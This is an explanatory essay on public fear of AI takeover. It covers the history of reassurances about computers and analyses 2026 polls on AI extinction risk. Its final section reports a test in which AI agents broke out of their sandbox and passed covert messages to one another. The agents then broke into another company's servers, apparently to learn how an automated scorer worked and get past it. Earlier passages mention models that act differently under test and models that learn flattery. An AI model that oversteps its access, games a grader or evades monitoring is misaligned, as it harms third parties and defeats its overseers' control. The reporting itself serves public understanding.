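# Public fear of AI takeover and how to communicate about it accurately

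## The fear of AI takeover and earlier attempts to calm it

In an AI takeover, which has never happened, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would gain lasting power over human affairs against the will of the people affected. Novelists and playwrights imagined this before electronic computers existed, newspapers linked it to the first such computers in the 1940s, and some of the people who build AI systems have warned of it since 2023. Engineers, companies and journalists have tried to talk the public out of the fear for about eighty years. Their favourite argument was that a computer does only what people tell it to do. That was a fair description of the computers of 1946 but is a poor one of the AI systems of 2026, so anyone trying to calm the public today can't simply reuse it.

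### Algorithms, models and agents

An algorithm is a list of steps that leads from a starting point to a result. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the procedure a shop's computer uses to sort orders by date. In an ordinary program, a person wrote those steps line by line.

An AI model is a program too. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, but nobody wrote the steps between the two. Instead, the developers wrote a training algorithm that runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring the next output closer. After enough of these adjustments, the model can translate a letter or write a working program. Its skill is stored in billions of numbers that no person chose individually.

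An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. If someone asks an agent to book a trip, for example, the model produces an instruction to search for flights, the software around it runs the search and returns the result, and the model produces the next instruction. This repeats until the trip is booked. Agents matter for the fear of takeover because an agent with access to a company's servers can change what is on them, whereas a threatening sentence from a model can affect only the person who reads it.

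Many stories of AI takeover involve a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The definition of takeover doesn't require one, and a less capable system could in principle gain lasting power if people had already put it in charge of enough of their affairs.

### Takeover, loss of control and extinction

Public debate tends to conflate loss of control with takeover. People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct, restrain or shut it down. This loss can be partial, and it can last only an hour. If an agent keeps deleting files while its operators look for a way to stop it, they have lost control of it for that time, but nobody would call that a takeover. A takeover would also require the system to gain power over human affairs and keep it.

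Extinction, the death of every human being, could happen without a takeover, for instance if people used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a disease that killed everyone. A takeover could also happen without extinction, if people survived but had no say in how they lived.

Some research treats loss of control as a distinct risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, puts the assessment of loss-of-control risk under a separate heading. Survey questions often combine different outcomes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard how probable it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Greg Kestin teaches physics at Harvard. Nate Soares, who spoke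 at the event, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. They took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Combining the two outcomes is defensible because both would be terrible and irreversible. But the answers don't distinguish people who expect to die from people who expect to live under the rule of machines, and anyone who hopes to talk to them about their fear needs to know which outcome they expect.

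### What makes a fear unfounded

A fear is unfounded if it rests on a claim that the evidence contradicts, or if a person holds it with more certainty than the evidence supports. How strongly the person feels it and how much the scenario resembles a film are irrelevant.

AI systems still produce faulty code, false information and misleading advice, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international review of the research. This contradicts the belief of someone who fears AI systems because they never make mistakes, so that no human could ever catch one in an error.

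Someone else worries that an AI model could behave well while its developers test it and differently once the public has it. The evidence supports this worry. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the same review, some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. It would therefore be false to tell this person that the worry has no basis, though it would be fair to add that this ability is a long way from a plan to seize power.

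The evidence doesn't settle whether AI systems will one day take over. Tests on current systems can make a takeover look more or less plausible but can't establish what future systems will do, and researchers disagree about it. A person who fears that a takeover might happen therefore doesn't have an unfounded fear, but a person who is sure it will happen by 2030 does, because the evidence doesn't support that certainty. An expert who reassures people that a takeover can never happen is also claiming more certainty than the evidence supports.

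### From Butler to the "giant brain"

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving faster than any animal, that people were already becoming their attendants, and that machines would eventually be the masters. He advised destroying them all. His 1872 novel *Erewhon* described a country that had followed similar advice. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek wrote the other familiar version of the story in *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, in which artificial workers rise against their makers and kill everyone but one man. The play also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Most people picture a takeover as a revolt like the one in Čapek's play, rather than as machines gaining control because people come to depend on them, as Butler described.

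Newspapers soon had a real machine to attach these stories to. On 14 February 1946 the press came to the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia to see ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer built to calculate artillery tables. The mathematician Arthur Burks pushed a button and the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would have taken to reach its target.

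The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin examined press coverage of early computers in "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993), and reworked much of that study two years later for ENIAC's anniversary. For the later paper, *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) gathered 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the words in their headlines. Editors had presented the machine as a brain, a robot or a person about as readily as a calculator, and had described it as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* wrote that the brain "Thinks Faster than Einstein", and a writer for the *Los Alamos Times* called it "a mathematical Frankenstein". A few papers were more sober, including the *New York Times*, whose headline said only that the computer might speed up engineering.

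Reporters share the blame with ENIAC's backers. Martin points out that a dramatic press conference was one way for the backers to answer critics who thought the machine a waste of money, and to win public support for spending on its successor.

Corrections began on the first day, when the War Department cautioned in an article that the machine did not replace creative human thinking. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told the *Baltimore Sun* the same. Later that year the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to the London *Times* to object to its headline "An Electronic Brain", and the editors printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading. At about the same time, a British government department announced the country's planned computer as a "New Automatic Brain". In an article headlined "'Brain' Machine Makes Slowpoke of Man", Alan Turing, who had conceived that computer,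 denied that it could be a complete substitute for the human brain.

Martin points to surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991, which all found that "a significant number" of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines, despite corrections to the headlines. They agreed, for example, that there was no limit to what the machines could do, or that "electronic brain machines" were strange and frightening. She concludes that the press had shaped this view for decades.

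The surveys are good evidence that the belief lasted, but much weaker evidence of where it came from. Martin studied headlines rather than whole articles and had no measure of opinion from before 1946. The earliest survey came seventeen years after the press conference, by which time people had also seen computers in advertisements, cartoons and films. Nor do the surveys show that the corrections were useless, because nobody knows how many people would have held the belief without them. Awe is also not quite the same as fear, since someone who thought in 1963 that computers had no limits may have been delighted.

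### "Only what it is told"

By the 1950s the worry had become a commercial problem. Edmund Berkeley, a computer consultant, had published the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, in 1949. Magazines took up the theme, with *Time* asking whether man could build a superman and *Collier's* asking readers whether a mechanical brain could replace them. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) describes how IBM, the leading computer maker, began in the early 1950s to reassure the public that computers were not about "to take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants".

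As part of that effort, IBM helped to sponsor *Desk Set* (1957), a romantic comedy in which a computer arrives in the reference library of a television network and the librarians expect to lose their jobs. When someone mistakenly asks the computer about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, it malfunctions and has to be fixed with a bobby pin. Ensmenger sums up the film's message as being that computers are "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters".

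Most office workers mainly feared for their jobs, and on that point the reassurance held up fairly well in the short run. In Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the historian Charles Yood cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies that found nine layoffs among 2,800 employees affected by a new computer. Yood warns that the number makes the employers look better than they were, because some moved staff to other departments and counted on women leaving when they married or had children. He also notes that workers had not believed their managers' promises, because efficiency experts were going round the office asking everyone what they did all day.

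The computer industry answered fears of takeover with an idea that went back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". An essayist in The American Scholar reads this as two claims, that a computer can do everything people know how to instruct it to do and that it can do nothing else. The industry used the second claim as reassurance. According to the trade publication IT Jungle (2014), IBM gave its sales staff the line that "computers can only do what we program them to do". This account was published decades later and the wording may have been polished in retelling, but it fits what IBM's leaders said in public. In 1960 the company's chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., promised that computers would "never rob man of his initiative", a remark that Infostory's *Man Vs. Machine* (2014) reproduces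 from a later book.

This argument is stronger than it may sound today. If every step a machine takes comes from an instruction that a person wrote, the machine has no source for purposes of its own. It may still do harm, since programmers make mistakes, but somebody can in principle read the program, find the faulty line and change it.

The problem with the standard reassurance about computers was already visible by 1964. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in *Fortune*, repeated that a computer "still must be told not merely what to do, but how". It then described a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a consultant at IBM. Samuel had given the program one routine for storing past positions and their outcomes, and another for improving how it evaluated new ones. It improved steadily until it regularly beat him. Samuel had told it how to learn but not which moves to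 make, and he couldn't have supplied moves that would beat him.

Samuel was unmoved. He said the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that a machine would never do anything until someone had understood the task well enough to show it how. He allowed one exception, which was that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He put the chance of that at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. In the same passage, Burck mentions the Perceptron, a device the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built at Cornell. It learned to recognise letters by strengthening its internal connections whenever it responded successfully.

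Today's AI models are neural networks, as the Perceptron was. They are not copies of the brain, so Samuel's odds don't apply to them directly, but his main premise, that developers must understand how a task works before a machine can perform it, no longer holds. Trained models can tell jokes and summarise contracts, although no one can write down the full rules for either task.

People choose the training examples, the measure of success and, later, the tools that an agent may use, but a model can still pick up habits that nobody intended. If developers reward answers that human raters like, the model may learn to flatter, because raters like flattery. No line of code contains an instruction to flatter, so developers can't remove the habit by deleting one. They have to train the model again and check whether the habit has gone.

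The old slogan is still true in a narrow sense. The hardware executes its instructions, and people remain responsible for what they build and release. But it no longer follows that the system will do only what its makers intended, which was the comforting part. That doesn't show that the system has a will of its own or that the fear is right. Some people in computing disliked the slogan long before modern AI. Creative Computing (1977), a hobbyists' magazine, printed an attack on it, calling it "the stupid computer myth" and saying it was damaging because it constrains people's thinking.

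The slogan that computers only do what they are told did not address the fear that people would hand over their decisions because a computer's judgments look so neat and clean. Burck distinguished this fear from the worry that computers would outwit people. He cited David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, an academic and a psychologist in Seattle, who had warned in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to decide anything. Obedient machines can still take control from people this way, which is Butler's route to takeover rather than Čapek's.

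Denials may even have helped keep public attention on the subject. *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, a study of AI as a technological myth, compares the early disputes about AI with those about parapsychology and argues that sceptics added to the attention the idea received. This historical argument does not rest on measurements of what audiences believed, but it fits the record of the 1940s, when nearly every correction repeated the word "brain".

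### From reassurance to warning

In 1946 the press alarmed the public about computers while the people who built them calmed it. On 30 May 2023 the warning came from people who build AI. They signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won computing's highest prize, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who had signed.

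The statement was deliberately brief. Its drafters explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The signatories gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and they did not mention takeover or loss of control. They ranked the risk as a priority but did not estimate its size. The headline on the Center's own press release blurred this distinction the same day by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

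For the next three years, the warning was mostly about the future. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their agents had acted outside the limits of a test, and some of the industry's leaders called for slower development. Anyone who now tells a worried audience that AI systems do only what they are told will face listeners who have read the companies' own accounts of systems doing otherwise.

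## Finding out what people are afraid of

Over five weeks in September and October 2026, three polling teams asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity. Their headline figures were 63%, 73% and 33%. The figures differ because the teams asked about different things and drew the line between worried and unworried people in different places. A communicator who takes any one of them as the share of the public that fears an AI takeover will put a lot of effort into answering a fear that many listeners don't have.

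### Concern, belief, priority and distress

Someone can feel uneasy when they think about AI, believe that a particular outcome such as extinction is likely, rank AI above or below their other worries, or be so distressed that they sleep badly or stop making plans. People often have one of these without the others. For example, a father may lie awake over an outcome he gives a one-in-fifty chance, while his neighbour thinks humanity will probably die out but hasn't thought about it in months.

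Survey questions about concern count the most people because they include every kind of worry about AI. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June in which 73% of Americans said they were worried about the increased use of AI. They also quoted Lauren Hayes, a clinical psychologist in Washington state, who was concerned because a few of her clients were consulting AI about their anxiety between therapy sessions. Hayes is worried about AI, but a talk on AI takeover would not address her worry.

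People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without making it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Their answers don't show that they "don't care", though. With only two issues to choose, someone who is behind on the rent may leave out a danger they take seriously. Others may leave AI out because they can't see what a politician would do about it.

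None of this measures distress. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on the poll that produced the 63%, but the people in that majority had rated the size of a risk. Some of them may well be terrified. To find out how many, a pollster would have to ask about their sleep, work or appetite, which a rating of "moderate" risk doesn't measure.

### Three polls of the same public

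Public First, a London research firm, ran the first of the three polls online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 adults said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. The 63% is the sum of these three groups.

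The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 73% is the sum of the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October and asked them to rate possible consequences of AI's growth. Thirty-three percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report.

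| Poll | What people rated | Answers in the headline figure | Headline figure | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | "Almost certain", "significant", moderate | 63% | 37% (without "moderate") |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned, somewhat concerned | 73% | 38% (without "somewhat") |
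| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | "High risk" | 33% | 33% |

Leaving out the middle answers shrinks the spread from 40 points to five. Some of the close agreement in the last column must be luck, because being very concerned about something isn't the same as thinking it a significant risk. But public opinion looks fairly stable across the polls. About a third of American adults chose a strong answer, whichever team was asking, and roughly a quarter to a third chose a middle answer when the pollsters offered one.

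People in the middle group are the hardest to interpret, because "moderate" has no number attached. One person may mean a 5% chance and another 40%. The word's meaning also depends on the event. Many people would call a 5% chance of rain low but a 5% chance of a plane crash outrageously high, and nobody knows which standard they apply to the destruction of humanity.

Quinnipiac's wording brings in even more people, because someone can reasonably be concerned about a threat that "could potentially" arise while thinking it very improbable. ABC's wording leaves people out. Someone who would probably refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing might still hesitate to call a 10% chance of extinction a high risk.

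Journalists then lose some of these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Someone who picks "very low risk" also thinks it could happen, so the share who accept the possibility is probably higher than 63%. The share who expect it is closer to the 17% who said it was almost certain. A speaker who tells an audience that "most Americans think AI will destroy us" is therefore misreporting the poll, which found that most people see some risk of this, not that most expect it.

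The samples differ too, but this matters less. Ipsos recruits its panel at random, while Public First interviewed people online. The margins of error are about two points for Politico's poll and two to three for ABC's, far too small to explain the 30-point gap between them.

Far fewer of ABC's respondents saw a high risk of extinction than of the other dangers they rated. Of those surveyed, 73% saw a high risk of secure computer systems being hacked, 65% of many jobs being lost, and 54% of economic inequality growing. Most relevant to takeover, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is close to the takeover Samuel Butler imagined, which comes about through dependence on machines. Nearly twice as many Americans rated this a high risk as rated extinction one, and majorities of both parties did so. A communicator who prepares only to discuss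 the robot revolt seen in films will not be ready to address this concern.

### How the question shapes the answer

A 2023 test by YouGov is evidence against the idea that people's fear of AI is merely a product of how pollsters ask about it. In its first poll, YouGov asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of profound risks before asking how concerned people were that AI might end humanity. In a second poll, it dropped that lead-in and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, so that respondents didn't have to assume AI could be one. Concern was almost identical, with 18% very concerned. This was one test by one company, and the second poll sampled adult citizens instead of all adults.

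Other features of a question clearly do matter, such as whether people have to choose between statements or can agree with all of them. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, 1,770 adults rated how likely they thought several futures were. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025), 61% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, but 63% said the same of AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. The two shares add up to 124%, so more than a fifth of respondents must have said both.

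That pair of answers probably reflects many people agreeing with whatever sounded plausible, which is common in surveys, though a careful person could perhaps defend it by saying that the future is wide open and each is "somewhat likely". In the same poll, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Seven months later, only 27% of The Argument's voters said extinction was likely. The two polls differ in several ways, including who took part and whether the question was about destruction or extinction, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Neither number should go into a speech as "the share of people who expect AI to kill us".

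Campaign groups write some of the most leading questions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) includes a question on whether AI could, in the next few years, be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or by blackmailing users. Respondents could answer only yes, no or unsure, and 63% said yes. It would be odd to say no, because the question is only about whether something could happen and it gives alarming examples. It also groups a weapon that could kill millions with a threat against one person. Politico's poll also produced a figure of 63%, but the two figures are unrelated.

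The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that such AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Reports of this finding should include the condition, because a person can think harm is very likely without safeguards and also believe that developers will build them.

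Companies that sell AI have an interest in polls that show little fear of it. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in the autumn of 2025, and anyone quoting the results should first know that Google paid for the survey. Readers should also know who paid for a poll on "AI anxiety" if it comes from a company that sells therapy. A sponsored result can still be accurate, and Ipsos also worked on the ABC poll, but a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The full questionnaire therefore matters more than it does for an independent poll. If the sponsor hasn't published it, it is safer to leave the figure out.

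A much better question about belief has existed since 2019. In the questionnaire reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix B*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked how likely a given global risk was to happen within the next ten years. People answered on a slider labelled from "very unlikely" (less than 5%) to "very likely" (more than 95%), or said they didn't know. The researchers then asked separately how bad the effects would be, from minimal to catastrophic. This avoids most of the trouble with "moderate risk" because it specifies the period, defines the labels and separates the chance of a harm from its size.

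Ten years may be the wrong period for some fears. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about extinction within 10 years and within 50. Someone who is calm about the next decade may be very worried about their grandchildren, and would answer the two questions quite differently.

### Which harm, and who does it

Even a perfect estimate of how many people fear disaster wouldn't tell us what kind of disaster they have in mind. Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

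The 33% understates how many Americans fear AI agents, because the question made people choose one fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which let people say yes to both, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to do harm. Both polls put misuse by people first, which is a good reason to trust that order. But a speaker who takes the 33% as the size of the fear, and so skips over autonomous systems, will leave out something that most of the audience worries about.

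The two fears need different answers. Someone who is afraid that a terrorist will use AI to design a disease won't be reassured to hear that AI systems have no desire for power. They might even find it insulting, since they never claimed otherwise.

In all of these questions, the pollster names the danger first. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a series of polls of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, asked people to explain in their own words why they thought AI was unsafe. The main reasons were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it, and that it lacks sufficient control and regulation. Takeover isn't among them, although some people who gave the last reason may have had it in mind. People were explaining why they distrusted AI, which isn't quite the same as describing a fear. They also answered a year before AI companies disclosed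 that their agents had broken out of tests, so the same question might prompt more mentions of rogue agents today. Still, the answers suggest that people often agree that takeover is a danger when a pollster raises it, but less often bring it up first.

McClain and Park (2026) note in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that job loss was already among the top reasons for Americans' concern about AI in 2021. By June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears included AI for the first time in 2026, and two AI fears reached its top ten. Popular Science reports that 51.9% of respondents feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% that it would damage the economy. Both ranked below the fear of corrupt government officials, at 61.1%.

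Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on a poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose answers show how these layers fit together. His first concern was jobs, including his own, and he could picture driverless trucks on the interstate day and night. He mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which machines set out to exterminate humanity, only afterwards, and partly to explain other people, who he said "relate to that". He also said he didn't know where AI would end up and had no way of controlling it. A pollster could fairly count Theusch as worried about losing control of AI, but someone who began by telling him why *The Terminator* is unrealistic would miss most of what he said.

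In the same report, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This figure is easy to misuse because it measures what people think the government should do, and they can hold that view without expecting disaster.

### Changes over time

Pew Research Center has the longest run of comparable answers. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park report that 37% said yes in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, made the technology familiar.

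The total has held steady since then, but concern has risen among younger adults and fallen among middle-aged ones. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Someone preparing a talk from the 2023 figures would expect students to be less worried than their parents, but the reverse is now more likely.

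Pew's question is about daily life, so it doesn't track fear of takeover, on which polling is patchy. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation, almost the same as Politico's 63% three years later. The share who were "very concerned" about the end of humanity was 18% in YouGov's 2023 poll and 38% in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll. Together, these figures might suggest that about as many people as before accept the possibility but far more now feel strongly about it. That is plausible, but the polls don't establish a trend because different companies asked different questions.

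It is also unclear how much the incidents of summer 2026 frightened people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern in a poll from 18 to 21 September, but other measures hardly moved. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In Quinnipiac's September poll, after the incidents, it was 53%. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, 39% in a September poll of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, against 36% in August. With samples of about that size, a three-point change could easily be chance. Inattention doesn't explain the lack of movement,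 since 69% in the same poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. One possible reason is that questions about daily life and society don't measure fear of rogue agents.

### Party, age and country

In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov found the same order in September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Donald Trump, a Republican, has called the warnings a hoax. This may have influenced his supporters, but polls like these can't show whether it did.

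The two parties' voters are closer at the extreme. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) broke down Politico's figures by 2024 vote, and the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They differed mainly on the next answer down, a "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. So a communicator can't guess from someone's politics whether they are among the most frightened.

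Age is no better a guide, because which generation looks more worried depends on what the pollster asks. In ABC's poll, Americans under 30 were the most likely to say AI was bad for society, at 65%, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Pew's survey, people aged 65 and over were the most concerned, at 59%, followed by the under-30s.

Politico asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the results, between 55% and 65% of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or saw none. On average, 12% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Americans were about as likely as people elsewhere to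 see some risk, but more of them (17%) thought destruction was almost certain.

From 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI might get out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported that "over 60%" said they were justified, but its own breakdown, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", adds up to 59%. Another 31% called the fears exaggerated and 10% found it hard to say. The share calling the fears justified rose steadily with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60.

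This question is about loss of control, not extinction, and respondents judge whether a fear is justified without saying whether they have it. A Russian who isn't afraid could still answer "definitely justified". Comparing the 59% with Politico's 63% therefore doesn't show that Russians are a little less afraid than Americans.

### Questions to put to an audience

National figures are only a rough guide to what a particular audience fears, and asking the audience takes only a few minutes. The order of the questions matters, because once a speaker has mentioned takeover, nobody can tell who would have raised it unprompted. Written answers are better than a show of hands, because people look round to see what their neighbours are doing. If time is very short, the first two questions are the most important to keep.

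1. **What, if anything, worries you about AI?** This should come before any mention of takeover, and "nothing" has to be an acceptable answer. If people write about their jobs or about fake videos, they need a talk about jobs or fake videos.

2. **What do you picture happening, and who or what makes it happen?** The answers separate misuse by people from systems acting on their own, and extinction from a slow loss of control. A fear of misuse calls for an account of who can get hold of the technology and what stops them. For a fear of systems acting alone, people need to hear what current systems have and haven't done.

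3. **How likely do you think that is, from 0 to 100, and by when?** This calls for probabilities and an honest account of how far experts disagree. Someone who answers "100, by 2030" needs correcting, while someone who answers "5, in my lifetime" may not.

4. **What have you seen or read that makes you think so?** Often it will be one news story or one video. The useful reply is then about that story: what happened, what the headline left out, and which parts of it are true.

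5. **What worries you more than this?** A long list means that the subject deserves a short answer. If the list is empty, the person will probably want detail, and will notice if a speaker skips the difficult parts.

6. **Has it affected your sleep, your work or your plans?** This one is for a private conversation, never for a show of hands. Someone who says yes may need support from another person, or from a clinician if it goes on, more than they need another explanation of how AI works.

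## Judging which fears current AI systems support

No AI system rules over people in late 2026, and there is no public evidence that one is close to doing so. A communicator can say this to anyone who fears it has already happened. But the evidence doesn't support the broader reassurance that AI systems stay within the limits people set, or that people will always be able to stop one that doesn't. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company. OpenAI realised this a week after that company shut them out.

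For a takeover to happen, four conditions would have to hold at once. An AI system would have to be capable of gaining power and keeping it. It would have to act against what people want. It would need access to real systems, such as servers, bank accounts or power stations. And people would have to fail to notice what it was doing, or notice but fail to stop it. These conditions are worth checking separately because the evidence for some is far stronger than for others. An alarming news story usually bears on only one or two of them, though the July breach bears on all four.

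### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data, during a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that it switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure everything the models could do. It relied on a sealed-off computing environment to contain them. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

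Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records.

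Those records include the text each model generated while working through its task. When investigators report what agents "believed" or "wanted", they are summarising this text, which isn't always a faithful guide to what produced a model's actions. According to the text, the agents expected an automated scorer to read their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They already had a way to produce the right answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could get past it. In its own account, OpenAI puts more weight on stealing solutions as the motive. In either case the break-in was unnecessary, because OpenAI had not set up any such check and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

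Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. They went from a foothold on one server to broad access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached the live product. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

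The attack had largely subsided before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems. The next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and it then stopped the test. By 23 July it had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more saved version.

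The outline of these events is well supported, because Hugging Face was investigating the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and the two companies found the same stolen credentials. The evidence about motive is weaker. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues warn that they made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions.

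### Enough capability

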